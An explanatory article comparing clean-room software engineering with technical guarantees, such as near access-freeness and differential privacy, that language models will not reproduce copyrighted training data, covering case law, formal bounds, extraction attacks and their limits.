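# Clean-room methods as a model for guaranteeing that language models do not reproduce training data

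## What a clean room is, and what would correspond to it in a language model

Clean-room design is a way of building a product that does the same job as an existing one without copying it. A company separates the people who have seen the original from the people who build the replacement, and controls what passes between them. If the builders had no access to the original, any likeness between the two products must come from independent work. The method became well known in the 1980s, when computer companies used it to defend against software copyright suits. Companies now also use it to answer claims that they took trade secrets.

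Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar problem. Developers train them on enormous quantities of existing text, and the finished models sometimes output passages of that text almost word for word. Authors and publishers have sued over this. A developer would like to show, as a clean-room builder can, that the product does not copy, but a language model gets its abilities from the works it should not reproduce.

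### How the procedure works

The best-known clean room produced a BIOS, the small program that starts a personal computer and connects its operating system to the hardware. In the early 1980s IBM's rivals wanted to sell machines that ran the same software as the IBM PC, so they needed a BIOS that behaved like IBM's. IBM held the copyright in its version and had printed the source code (the program as its programmers wrote it) in a technical manual, so a rival could hardly claim that its staff had no chance to read it. IBM pursued several makers of compatible machines, including Corona Data Systems and Eagle Computer, and they had to rewrite their code.

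Phoenix Technologies, a software company, took more care. Its engineers studied IBM's code, about eight kilobytes, and described everything it did without using any of the code. Phoenix then brought in programmers who had never seen IBM's BIOS to write a new one from the description. When the company announced the product in July 1984, it stressed that its programmer had no earlier experience even with Intel's processors, the kind inside the IBM PC.

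Lee Hollaar describes the general procedure in Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old*, part of a 2002 treatise on the law of software. With the record-keeping that lawyers now recommend, it runs as follows:

1. A first team finds out how the original works. It may read the source code, convert the machine-readable version back into something a person can read (disassembly), run tests, or study the manuals.
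2. The same team writes a functional specification, a full technical description of what the program does.
3. A lawyer checks the specification and takes out anything that copyright protects.
4. A second team, which has never seen the original code and ideally has never seen the product at all, writes the new program from the specification alone.
5. The company keeps records of who belonged to each team and of everything that passed between them.

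The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, describes the last step in detail in its *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), written with trade secrets in mind. A written protocol names the members of the "dirty" and "clean" teams and gives the dates when each person joined or left. Clean-team members may have to fill in a questionnaire about their earlier jobs and sign an assurance. A monitor reads the specification and sends it back to the dirty team until nothing protected remains in it. The clean team's questions, and the answers to them, also go through the monitor. Some protocols require the dirty team to link every item in the specification to a public source or to the company's own documented know-how. Courts have sometimes appointed a magistrate judge as monitor. Such a monitor is independent but may not know the technology well enough to recognise protected material.

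### The law behind it

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the underlying ideas. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a cookbook, where copyright may cover the text and pictures but anyone may use the method for cooking a dish. The rough equivalent for software is that anyone may write a program with the same functions, provided they write their own code. This is why one team can lawfully give the specification to the other.

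Some ideas can be expressed in only one or a few ways. Lawyers then say that the idea and its expression merge, and copying the expression is not infringement, because a ban would give the copyright owner a monopoly on the idea.

A claimant has to prove that the defendant copied. Direct evidence is rare, so claimants usually show access and substantial similarity, as Judge Walker (1992) explained in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* Access means a reasonable opportunity to have seen the original work. Substantial similarity means that the later work is close enough to the protected expression of the earlier one. If the second author worked independently, there is no infringement, however alike the results. Access can be easy to prove. Cohen treats a work's availability online as an example of access.

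Copying does not have to be deliberate. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright of "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", since he had heard the earlier song years before and could have copied it unconsciously. A programmer who has read the original source code likewise cannot rule out having copied it unconsciously. A clean room is meant to staff the project with people who can rule this out because they have not read that code.

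A clean room also does not help against patent claims, because independent invention is no defence to them.

### What clean rooms have proved in court

Phoenix used its clean room as a precaution, but in the first US trial where a clean-room argument succeeded, the clean room came after the product. Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying the microcode (the lowest-level instructions inside a processor) of its 8086 and 8088 chips. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), Intel pointed to similar errors in both versions, while NEC replied that the hardware left programmers little choice. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, Judge Gray (1989) put the burden of showing such constraints on the alleged infringer.

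NEC's own engineers had not worked behind a strict wall, so the company gave an outside engineer the hardware and specifications, but neither company's microcode, and asked for a fresh version. This gave an estimate of how similar the code would be if its writer had no access to Intel's. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported that NEC found the new version very similar to Intel's code, while Intel saw significant differences. Gray accepted it as evidence that function explained the similarities in certain routines. He ruled that copyright protects microcode but that Intel had not proved infringement. He also ruled, as Tech Monitor noted, that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by allowing chips to be distributed without a copyright notice.

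In the Altai case, a company used a clean room to replace code that had already been copied. Claude Arney, a programmer, left Computer Associates for its competitor Altai and secretly took the source code of a component called ADAPTER with him. About 30% of OSCAR 3.4, the program he then wrote for Altai, came from it. Altai learned of this when Computer Associates sued. It locked Arney's copy away, excluded him from the project and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on the old version. They worked from a description of the operating-system services that the program needed, and finished OSCAR 3.5 in about six months. Altai had to pay $364,444 for infringement in the old version, but the new version did not infringe.

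The appeals court did not rely on the wall to reach that result, however. Like the trial judge, it assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER even for the rewrite, and it decided the case on similarity alone. The clean room therefore mattered because it produced a program with little protected expression in it. An Illinois federal court reasoned similarly in *Nordstrom Consulting v. M & S Technologies* (2008). It rejected the concern that people who knew the old source code had tainted the clean room, because the claimant would still have had to prove substantial similarity.

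A defendant can also lose because of contamination. The Sedona Conference cites a 2014 appeal in which uPI Semiconductor had hired outside firms to design its new chips from scratch, but still lost because of evidence that protected material had got into them. In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), Atari wanted to make cartridges for Nintendo's game console, which needed a program called 10NES. It bought the products lawfully and worked out the code from the chips, but it had also obtained the source code from the government by submitting false information, according to a case summary from the U.S. Copyright Office. The lawyer Ralph Tener (1993), in *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering*, reads the decision as holding that the illicit copy "taints" reverse engineering that would otherwise have been fair use, the US doctrine that excuses some unlicensed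 copying.

Two further cases established that a company can win without a clean room. Accolade, a games company, disassembled Sega's cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and wrote up the requirements in a manual. Programmers who had not seen the disassembled code worked from that manual. The trial judge, quoted in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, still held it against Accolade that it "could have" programmed in a clean room, although a clean room also requires someone to study the original first. The appeals court reversed in 1992 and treated the copying during study as fair use. Connectix, which sold software that imitated Sony's game console, tried to separate its teams, gave up and had its engineers disassemble Sony's BIOS directly. It also won on appeal, in 2000, and the law firm Paul, Weiss cites that ruling for the principle that copying a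 program to reverse engineer it may be fair use. The Sedona Conference says that trade secret law does not generally require a clean room either. A clean room is a way of producing evidence, which courts weigh with the other evidence.

### How a language model learns and writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next becomes slightly more probable. This repeats over billions of texts, and a long book may reach the model as many separate pieces.

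Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor, set out generation in a compact form. Let V be the vocabulary of tokens and θ the weights. The model is a function

f_θ : Vʲ → P(V)

which takes a sequence of j tokens and returns a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model does not itself choose a token. A separate sampling procedure, g_φ, does that, with settings φ that control, for example, how much randomness to allow. The program adds the chosen token to the sequence and starts again. Starting from a prompt z, k rounds of this give k new tokens, which the authors write as (g_φ ∘ f_θ)ᵏ(z). The simplest sampling rule always takes the most probable token, so that the same prompt always gives the same text. After "once upon a", a model that has trained on fairy tales will very probably continue with "time".

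This mechanism does not separate general knowledge of English from knowledge of a particular page. If the weights make each next word of a newspaper article the most probable one, the program will write out the article by the same steps that produced "time".

To build a chatbot, developers usually continue training the model after the first large run (pre-training), using specialised data (fine-tuning) and examples of how they want it to behave (alignment). They then put the model inside a larger system, which may refuse certain prompts or check outputs against a database of protected works before anyone sees them.

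### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their essay because lawyers and engineers were using "memorization" to mean different things. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to generate such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. For example, a model that answers an innocent question with three paragraphs of a published article has regurgitated them, even though the user did not attempt extraction.

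Under these definitions, memorization happens in training, before anyone types a prompt, and regurgitation is only evidence of it. OpenAI took a different view when The New York Times sued it in December 2023. The newspaper had given GPT-4 the openings of its articles, and the model continued with hundreds of words that matched the originals except in scattered places. OpenAI called this misuse and suggested that the newspaper had picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the suit by arguing that a toothpick infringes too, because its length, measured precisely enough and converted into text by the right scheme, would reproduce today's Times.

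The comparison fails because the information comes from different places. Cowen's reader has to put the entire article into the choice of measurement and conversion scheme, and the toothpick adds nothing. The newspaper's lawyers supplied only an opening, sometimes a single sentence, so the next several hundred words must have come from the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann make a related point when they observe that a model, unlike a general-purpose copying machine, is better at producing some outputs than others. The argument is weaker when the continuation is shorter or more predictable. If a model continues "Once upon a" with "time", nobody can infer that it stores one particular fairy tale.

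Both authors stress that most learning is not memorization in this sense, and how much a model memorizes depends partly on the developer's choice of data and training method. They also conclude that a model that has memorized a work is itself a "copy" of it under US copyright law. Courts have begun to rule on this question.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Each part of the clean room has some counterpart in a language model, though none of them fits well.

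| In a clean room | Nearest counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| First team, which studies the original | The training run | Training changes the product itself as it goes through the works |
| Functional specification | The weights | No lawyer can read them and strike out a passage |
| Lawyer and monitor | Filters on training data and on outputs | They act before training and after generation, with no check on what the weights carry between |
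| Second team, which builds | The same model, generating text | It has already processed the originals |
| Records of people and documents | Records of the training data | They may show that the model did have access |

The fourth row matters most. A clean room works because two groups of people have separate memories and are connected by a document that a third person can read. In a language model, one network both reads and writes, so whatever it keeps from a work is available when it generates text, and there is no intermediate document to inspect.

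The training objective makes this worse. The first team at Phoenix had instructions to record what IBM's code did and leave out how IBM had written it. Next-token prediction instead rewards a model for predicting the exact words, which are the expression. The model also learns general patterns, because it can't store everything and because patterns help it predict many texts. But the objective doesn't separate ideas from wording, and for some texts the model keeps both. Legally, a model that has trained on a song is much closer to George Harrison, who had heard the song he was found to have copied, than to the Phoenix programmers, who had never seen IBM's code.

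A developer could in principle move the wall and keep the protected works out of training altogether, so that the entire model becomes the clean team. The Sedona Conference applies the same condition to AI coding agents that would stand in for human programmers behind the wall: it expects AI tools to help only if nobody trained them on the protected information. The clean room could also be hypothetical. Cohen compares the model that a developer actually trained with the one that the same method would have produced without the work, which resembles NEC's use of an outside engineer.

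### Three different claims

Developers who say that their model "does not copy" could mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The strongest guarantee is that the model never had access to the work. This is the true clean-room claim, and the evidence for it is a record of the training data. The record has to cover fine-tuning and alignment as well as pre-training, because each stage adds new text. It also has to cover copies. A novel missing from the list of files may still be present in long quotations, on fan sites or in a pirated version under another name. With billions of documents, it is hard to prove that a work is absent.

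A developer might instead claim that the weights hold no copy of the work. This can be true even if the model trained on the work, and probably is for a great many texts. But it is hard to prove, because under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition a model has memorized a text if it is possible to reconstruct the text from the model. One successful reconstruction proves memorization, but failed attempts don't prove that reconstruction is impossible.

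The third claim is that the outputs will not reproduce the work. It concerns the entire system, including any filters, so it can be true even if the weights contain copies of the work. In that case, it holds only while the filters stay in place, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without them. The claim also needs an exception for users who supply the text themselves. Cohen's example is a prompt that tells the model to print whatever follows, where the user is clearly responsible for the copying.

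A model that had no access to a text will hold no copy of it, apart from short or forced similarities like those NEC's engineer produced, and will not output a copy unless the user supplies the text. However, the absence of copies in a model's outputs is only weak evidence that its weights hold none, and weights that hold no copy do not show whether the developer trained on the text.

Only the claim of no access covers looser copying. Walker pointed out in the Altai case that copyright protects more than the literal text, since otherwise a plagiarist could escape "by immaterial variations". A translated novel may infringe even if it contains none of the original's words. So a developer could show that a model never produces a near-exact copy of any training text and still lose a suit over substantial similarity.

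### Personal data

The copyright clean room lets ideas and facts through and blocks expression, which makes it the wrong filter for personal data. If a training text contains somebody's home address or medical diagnosis, the harm comes from disclosing the fact, whether the model quotes the source or uses entirely new words. A specification containing "this person has this illness" would pass the copyright lawyer's review because it contains no protected expression. Conversely, Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue, and Cohen agrees, that copyright cannot be "reduced to privacy".

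Clean rooms for trade secrets offer a better model because revealing a trade secret, like revealing a personal fact, does harm in any wording. The Sedona Conference's version bars the dirty team from putting the protected information into the specification in any form or deriving the specification from it. The equivalent for a language model would be to keep the personal fact itself from influencing the weights, which is much stricter than keeping out a particular sentence.

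## Proofs that compare a model with one that never saw the work

A developer could make a comparison like NEC's for a language model by training a second model without the protected work and seeing how differently the two behave. If both give nearly the same probability to every output, the work can't have made much difference to the outputs.

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) formalized this comparison as near access-freeness (NAF) and proved what follows from the definition. They point out that NAF guarantees something only about outputs, so a model could hold its entire training set in its weights and still satisfy it.

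### The safe model and the bound

For each protected work C, NAF needs a safe model, safe_C, which had no access to C during training. Deleting C from the data and training again would produce one, but this takes a new training run for every work. Vyas and colleagues suggest substitutes that need fewer training runs, such as a single model trained only on carefully checked data, or only on texts older than C. Cohen warns that licences alone don't make data safe, because a licensed derivative can carry expression from an original that nobody licensed.

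Now take a model p, a prompt x and every possible output y. The *maximum divergence* between the models is the largest ratio of their probabilities, measured in bits:

Δ_max(p ‖ safe_C) = max over y of log₂ [ p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x) ]

A model is k-NAF if this number is at most k for every prompt and every protected work. Some methods only achieve a limit that varies with the prompt, written k_x.

Under this definition, no output is more than 2^k times as probable from p as from the safe model. Adding up all the outputs that resemble C gives the main result:

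p(output similar to C) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(output similar to C)

The inequality holds for any set of outputs, so it covers paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies, and nobody has to define similarity. It is useful only if the safe model is very unlikely to produce anything like C. For a long text, Vyas and colleagues expect that probability to shrink exponentially with length. The exception is when a prompt contains C and asks for it back. NAF permits the copy in that case because the safe model would reproduce it too.

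The largest k that still gives a guarantee depends on the work. The *surprisal* of a text, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the safe model gives it, so a text with probability 2^−230 has a surprisal of 230 bits. If k is at least as large as the surprisal, the right-hand side of the bound reaches 1 and the guarantee rules out nothing. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, proved that the same threshold applies to a whole family of divergence measures, then compared it with actual settings. Across 758 passages of protected text, the median surprisal of a 50-token stretch was about 230 bits. The paper tested *Anchored Decoding* (2026), by Jacqueline He and colleagues, which steers a strong model towards a safe one trained on permissively licensed text. At its authors' setting, the method allows about 4.3 bits per token, or nearly 870 bits for a reply of 200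 tokens. That is more than the surprisal of every passage in the test, so the guarantee does not rule out reproducing any of them.

A system whose guarantee is void will not necessarily copy. But in nine pairings of a safe model with a model that had memorized protected text, Vijayavallabh found that copying began when the budget per token reached between 0.88 and 1.17 times the surprisal per token. In practice, copying seems to start roughly where the guarantee becomes void.

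### Building a protected model from two halves

Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build a model that satisfies a bound of this kind without retraining for every work. Their CP algorithm (for "copy protection") assumes that each protected work appears in only one item of the training data. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into two parts that share no items.
2. Train one model, q1, on one part and another model, q2, on the other, using any training method.
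3. For each possible output, take the smaller of the two probabilities.
4. Divide by the total of these smaller probabilities, Z, so that they add up to 1.

Every protected work is missing from one of the two parts, so either q1 or q2 is a safe model for it. The new model gives any output at most 1/Z times its probability under either q1 or q2, so it satisfies the NAF bound with k_x = −log₂ Z. The total Z measures how much the two models overlap. It is 1 if they agree exactly and 0 if no output is possible under both.

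Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs: a protected poem and two ordinary replies. The poem was in the training data for the model q1, which memorized it.

| | Poem | Reply A | Reply B | Z | k_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | | |
| q2, trained without the poem | 0.001 | 0.549 | 0.45 | | |
| CP output | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.101 | 3.3 bits |
| q2, trained on a copy of the poem | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | | |
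| CP output | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.03 bits |

When only one half contains the poem, the smaller probabilities are 0.001, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 0.101. Dividing by that total lowers the poem's probability from 0.90 to about 0.01. This equals the bound, since 2^3.3 is about 9.9 and 9.9 × 0.001 is about 0.01. The two ordinary replies keep their proportions from q1.

Vyas and colleagues describe a variant that multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root. It limits the average of the log ratio (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) instead of the maximum. With the same numbers, the poem's probability would be about 9%.

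No program can list every possible text, so a developer has to apply CP one token at a time or use a method that needs only samples. The sampling method, CP-k, starts with a model p that trained on all the data. It draws an output and checks whether p gives it more than 2^k times the probability that either q1 or q2 gives it. If so, it discards the output and draws again. If a share ν of the draws pass, the final model is NAF with a limit of k + log₂(1/ν), so a filter that rejects half of all outputs adds one bit to the limit.

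They tested CP-k on an image generator after adding many copies of two pictures to a standard collection of small photographs. An ordinary model reproduced both pictures. With k set at 500 bits, CP-k discarded 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples copied either picture. A limit of 500 bits is large, but it is far below the roughly 7,680 bits they estimated as the surprisal of an exact copy of such a picture.

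### A copy in both halves

The last two rows of the table show what happens if the poem is also in the data for q2, perhaps as a quotation on a website. Both models have then memorized it, the smaller probability is 0.88, and the poem still comes out with probability 0.90, as it would without CP.

Meanwhile k_x falls from 3.3 bits to 0.03, apparently a much better guarantee, even though q2 is no longer safe. This bound measures only how close the protected model is to the comparison models. A developer who publishes k without evidence about the data behind the safe model has therefore shown very little.

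If a work appears in up to m items, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into m + 1 parts. At least one part must then be free of the work, and the algorithm takes the smallest of all m + 1 probabilities. This works on paper, but the parts get smaller as m grows. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, note that supposedly deduplicated datasets contained some items more than 60,000 times. They count the need to remove every duplicate and every similar work as a substantial practical obstacle to NAF. Exact duplicates are also the easy part, since protected expression can reach a model through "copies, derivatives or snippets", as Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2023) put it in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*

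They also complain that such methods make the opposite error of restricting material that anyone may use. CP takes no account of what copyright protects. If the poem in the table were out of copyright, or were replaced by a plain fact that only one document records, CP would still lower it to 0.01.

### Prompts that state only ideas

A NAF model can output a work word for word even if each work appears only once in the training data. Cohen gave two proofs of this, each using a specially designed training method.

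One construction adds a lookup table to an ordinary training method. The table pairs each training work with a description of its ideas, such as its theme and plot, which copyright does not protect. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work. Otherwise it answers as an ordinary model would. In Cohen's example, the model would respond to a request for rhyming advice about getting ahead in life, coping with fear and taking charge of one's actions by returning the Dr. Seuss book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

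CP does not suppress this, even though only one of the two models has the book in its table. That model gives probability 1 to the book and 0 to everything else, so the smaller of the two probabilities is 0 for every other output. The other model gives the book some tiny probability, as language models do for any text. The book is then the only output left, and dividing by Z makes its probability 1.

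In the three-output example, if q1 gives the poem a probability of 0.90, CP reduces it to 0.01. If q1 gives the poem 0.998 and each reply 0.001, CP leaves the poem at one third, and if q1 gives it 1, CP leaves it at 1. So CP protects least where a model has memorized most completely. This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because k_x rises with memorization until it equals the surprisal of the work, at which point the bound allows any probability.

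### Small leaks over many prompts

Cohen's other construction shows that a model can have a small k for every prompt and still reveal its entire training set.

Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, so it copies nothing. The model p treats a prompt as a position in the training data, stored as a long string of bits, and answers with the bit at that position slightly more often than chance. With k = 0.1, it can give the right bit about 53.6% of the time (2^0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.536). One answer gives almost no information about the bit. But a user who asks the same question a few thousand times and takes the majority answer will nearly always get the right bit, and with enough repetitions can rebuild the whole dataset with probability above 0.99. Larger values of k make this quicker. At k = 8, the model can output eight bits at a time, enough for one letter of plain text.

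No real safe model flips coins, but Cohen says the proof can be adapted to realistic models by hiding the bits in a statistical feature of ordinary outputs. The problem is that NAF limits each answer separately, while a user can ask any number of questions.

### Tainted training

Cohen calls a training method *tainted* if a single procedure, chosen in advance, lets a user of the resulting models copy from any training set. For every possible dataset and every work in it, a user who follows the procedure and receives only that work's ideas must produce something substantially similar to a training work with probability above 0.99.

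The procedure is fixed before anyone chooses the dataset, so it cannot contain the works, and the copied expression must come from the model. This excludes the case where a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back. Cohen argues that any meaningful definition of copyright protection must rule out tainted training, and both constructions show that NAF allows it.

These results show that a model can satisfy the definition of NAF and still copy. They do not show that ordinary training produces such models. Developers don't build chatbots around a lookup table of the training data, but a network that has memorized a text strongly enough may act like a lookup table for that text, and there is some experimental evidence of this.

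### The VA3 attack

Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi (2024) tested a version of CP-k on image generators with an attack called VA3. The attacker picks a protected picture, sends the same prompt many times and keeps the output closest to the picture. According to Cohen, using the picture's original caption as the prompt produced a copy in 0.40% of single attempts and in 13.64% of repeated attacks. Prompts that the researchers optimized using access to the model's internals produced copies much more often.

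Cohen gives more weight to the single attempts than to the repetition. The prompts were a few words long and contained no protected expression, yet some produced copies at rates that NAF should have made negligible. Cohen suspects that the models had memorized the pictures so strongly that the pictures survived the reweighting, as the book does in the lookup-table proof.

Cohen still sees three weaknesses in the study:

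- The attacker already knows the target and wants to copy it. Under such rules a user could simply supply the work, which proves nothing, although the short prompts in the experiments avoid this problem.
- The results do not apply to a model with one fixed k for all prompts.
- The researchers did not implement CP-k as Vyas and colleagues defined it. They kept a fixed share of the outputs, those with the lowest ratios, instead of applying a fixed limit to the ratio, so the original theorem doesn't directly cover what they tested.

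Cohen still considers the study strong evidence that CP-k has weaknesses. The change in the method is the most serious of the three, because a developer could fairly say that nobody has yet attacked the algorithm the proof covers.

### Would the guarantee help in court?

Vyas and colleagues based NAF on the legal idea of access. A developer would show that the output is close to what a model without access to the work would have produced. They thought this was a stronger guarantee than showing a lack of similarity, but left open whether courts would accept it.

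Lee and colleagues think this approach gets the law wrong. Copyright does excuse independent creation. In 1936 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and somehow composed it anew would be an author. But a developer whose model trained on the work is not in that position. A court asks whether the defendant copied, and it is no defence that the defendant would have copied the same thing from somewhere else. In a footnote, Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who copies an ode by an invented poet, Shmeats, and can't escape liability by arguing that they would otherwise have copied Keats's.

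When both halves contain a copy of the poem, q2 gives the poem a probability of 0.88 only because q2 trained on another copy. The developer could truthfully say that the protected model is within 0.03 bits of a model that never trained on this file, but that is the excuse Lee and colleagues reject.

Cohen, in an appendix on the legal relevance of NAF, agrees that the defence fails. If an output is substantially similar to a training work, the defendant had access to that work through the model, and a very close match may make separate proof of access unnecessary. Cohen concludes that access is a "red herring" in NAF, and that any protection comes from making similar outputs less likely. On this view, a developer can use NAF to reduce infringing outputs but not to excuse one that has occurred.

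### What it offers in ordinary use

The 2^k bound does limit copying when a model is given a single prompt that does not depend on the training data and the safe model it is compared with really is safe. Cohen's proofs do not contradict this, and Cohen accepts that NAF may give useful protection in many natural settings.

Vyas and colleagues tested how CP affects quality. They trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of a large collection of web text and used CP to combine each pair one token at a time. The combined models predicted text slightly better than either model alone, perhaps because averaging two models helps. For the larger pair, with 350 million weights each, the average k_x per token was 0.228 bits, about 7% of the average uncertainty about the next token. If every token matched these averages, the probability of reproducing a text would still fall exponentially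 with its length.

Memorized passages are not average, however. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) gives an example with ten possible tokens. One model has memorized a text and gives its next token a probability of 0.91 and each other token 0.01. The other model never trained on the text and gives all ten 0.1. CP then gives the memorized token 0.53, more than five times its probability under the second model. Over a long passage, such increases multiply. Segal and colleagues also ran extraction attacks and found that earlier NAF-based methods can be highly vulnerable.

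Their alternative divides each probability by the geometric mean of the probabilities before comparing the models, which lowers the memorized token in the example to 0.15. It also keeps only the most influential changes from fine-tuning, 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of 32,000 in their tests, and resets the rest to their values before fine-tuning. They report much smaller bounds and no visible loss of quality. But those bounds limit a different ratio, so the 2^k inequality does not carry over, and proving that they restrict extraction requires further assumptions. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) reports that another method, CP-Fuse, which balances the two models over the whole text so far, reproduced substantially less memorized text than CP.

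Vijayavallabh proposes a way to keep the budget from growing with the length of the output. The safe model writes n complete answers, and any rule, even a scoring program trained on protected works, can pick one. An answer can be chosen only if the safe model wrote it, so its probability is at most n times what the safe model gives it. With 64 answers, the limit is 6 bits for a reply of any length. The bits still add up over many prompts. If the scoring program worked together with the users, the guarantee for a typical 50-token passage would last for only 38 queries, counted across everyone who might pool results. The chosen answer can also be no better than the best one the safe model writes. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained safe models on protected passages, choosing among 64 answers increased their copying by up to seven times.

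## A clean-room definition, and what differential privacy proves under it

NAF compares two models one answer at a time, so a user can get around it by asking many questions or by prompting with a work's ideas. Cohen's definition, modelled on clean-room engineering, instead compares what a person ends up with after using each model, regardless of how many prompts they use or what they already know. It appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and a revised version followed in February 2026.

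No training method can stop a user from supplying a work and asking the model to repeat it, so Cohen tries to protect only *blameless* users, roughly those who would not have copied a work if the model had never learned from it.

### The imagined clean room

Cohen uses a *copyright dependency graph* to define when a model had no access to a work. The graph has an arrow from an older work to a newer one if the newer one *stems from* the older in a way that matters for copyright. Every work also stems from itself. Cohen assumes that a dataset gives access to a work only if the dataset contains something that stems from that work.

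*Scrubbing* a dataset of a work means deleting every item that stems from that work. If the work is the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road*, scrubbing takes out the cover and every parody of it. The definition then works like this:

1. Pick a protected work c and scrub the dataset of it.
2. Train a model on what remains, using the same method as for the real model.
3. Let the user work with this clean-room model until they have a finished piece.
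4. Find the probability that the piece is substantially similar to c, or to any other protected work from which nothing in the dataset stems.

The user is *β-blameless* if that probability is at most β for every choice of c and any outside information the user has. The outside information may include the protected work itself. In Cohen's example, Alice is writing a children's book and owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham*, and she still deserves some protection if she is careful.

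A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user of the real model, which is trained on the full dataset, has probability at most κ of producing something substantially similar to any protected work. So β describes how the user would behave in a hypothetical clean room, and κ bounds their risk of copying when they use the real model. The user decides how much risk to accept and then tries to be careful enough. The mathematics relies on the terms "substantial similarity" and "stems from" without defining them, so lawyers must decide what they cover.

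Unlike NAF, this definition rules out tainted training, in which one fixed procedure lets a user copy a work from any dataset given only the work's ideas. Suppose the same plot can be written in a thousand ways, so different that no text resembles two of them. The clean-room model has not seen the version in the dataset, so there is at least one version that the user has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching. If the dataset contains that version, the user is blameless at β = 0.001, but copies it more than 99% of the time with the real model. The training method therefore can't be clean for any small κ.

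### Differential privacy

Cohen then shows that an existing technique meets the definition under certain conditions. Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a training method. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ by one added or removed item. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

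Here a result is a trained model. One item can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 148 when ε = 5. δ allows a small further increase, whose maximum size is the same however unlikely the result was to begin with.

The usual way to get this property is DP-SGD, a modified version of the standard training algorithm. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes the average change to the weights that would improve the model's predictions on them. DP-SGD computes the change for each example separately and shrinks any change larger than a fixed size, so no example can move the weights far. It then adds random noise to the average. An accounting program combines the privacy loss from all the steps into one ε and one δ for the finished model.

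The inequality also covers everything that anyone later does with the model, whatever else they know. A user can send it a million prompts and pool the answers without weakening the guarantee. This removes the weakness that Cohen's bit-by-bit reconstruction exploited in NAF, but the developer has to add noise during training to get it.

A method can also be private without satisfying NAF. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* gives the example of a method that ignores its training data and always produces the same, wholly original text. This method is perfectly private, but it can violate NAF because the safe models might hardly ever produce that text.

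### The proof

The theorem requires a *golden dataset*, in which at most one item stems from each protected work. Such a dataset can include the *Abbey Road* cover or one parody of it, but not both. It can include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright.

Let N be the number of protected works from which something in the dataset stems. The proof has four steps:

1. Because the dataset is golden, scrubbing it of any protected work removes one item or none. The real and scrubbed datasets are therefore neighbours or identical.
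2. Differential privacy then applies to everything the user makes with the model. For each work c, the real probability of copying c is at most e^ε times the clean-room probability, plus δ. For a blameless user, that is at most e^ε β + δ.
3. For works that left no trace in the dataset, scrubbing changes nothing. The clean room and reality are the same, and the user's chance of copying any of these works is at most β.
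4. Adding up the N works in the dataset and the group outside it gives the total risk.

κ = (e^ε N + 1) β + N δ

A dataset that is golden today will usually remain so. Expiring copyrights only make the condition easier to meet, and nothing already in the dataset can stem from a work created later. The dataset could stop being golden if the law extended copyright to a new class of existing works.

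### Putting numbers into the formula

Cohen illustrates the result with ε = 5 and N = 200,000, leaving out δ. In the example, Stephen King will accept a risk of only 10⁻⁹ when writing his next bestseller, while somebody writing a wedding toast will accept 0.1. According to the paper, they need a β of about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶ respectively. These figures don't follow from the formula, which multiplies β by e⁵ × 200,000, or about 30 million.

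| | Accepted risk κ | β printed in the paper | Risk at the printed β | β the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Wedding toast | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | above 1, so no limit | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The difference matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The toast would be safe at either value by the printed figures, but only at 10⁻⁹ by the formula, where the risk is about 3%. The novelist would not be safe at either value by either calculation, and Cohen suggests that such a writer could do without the model.

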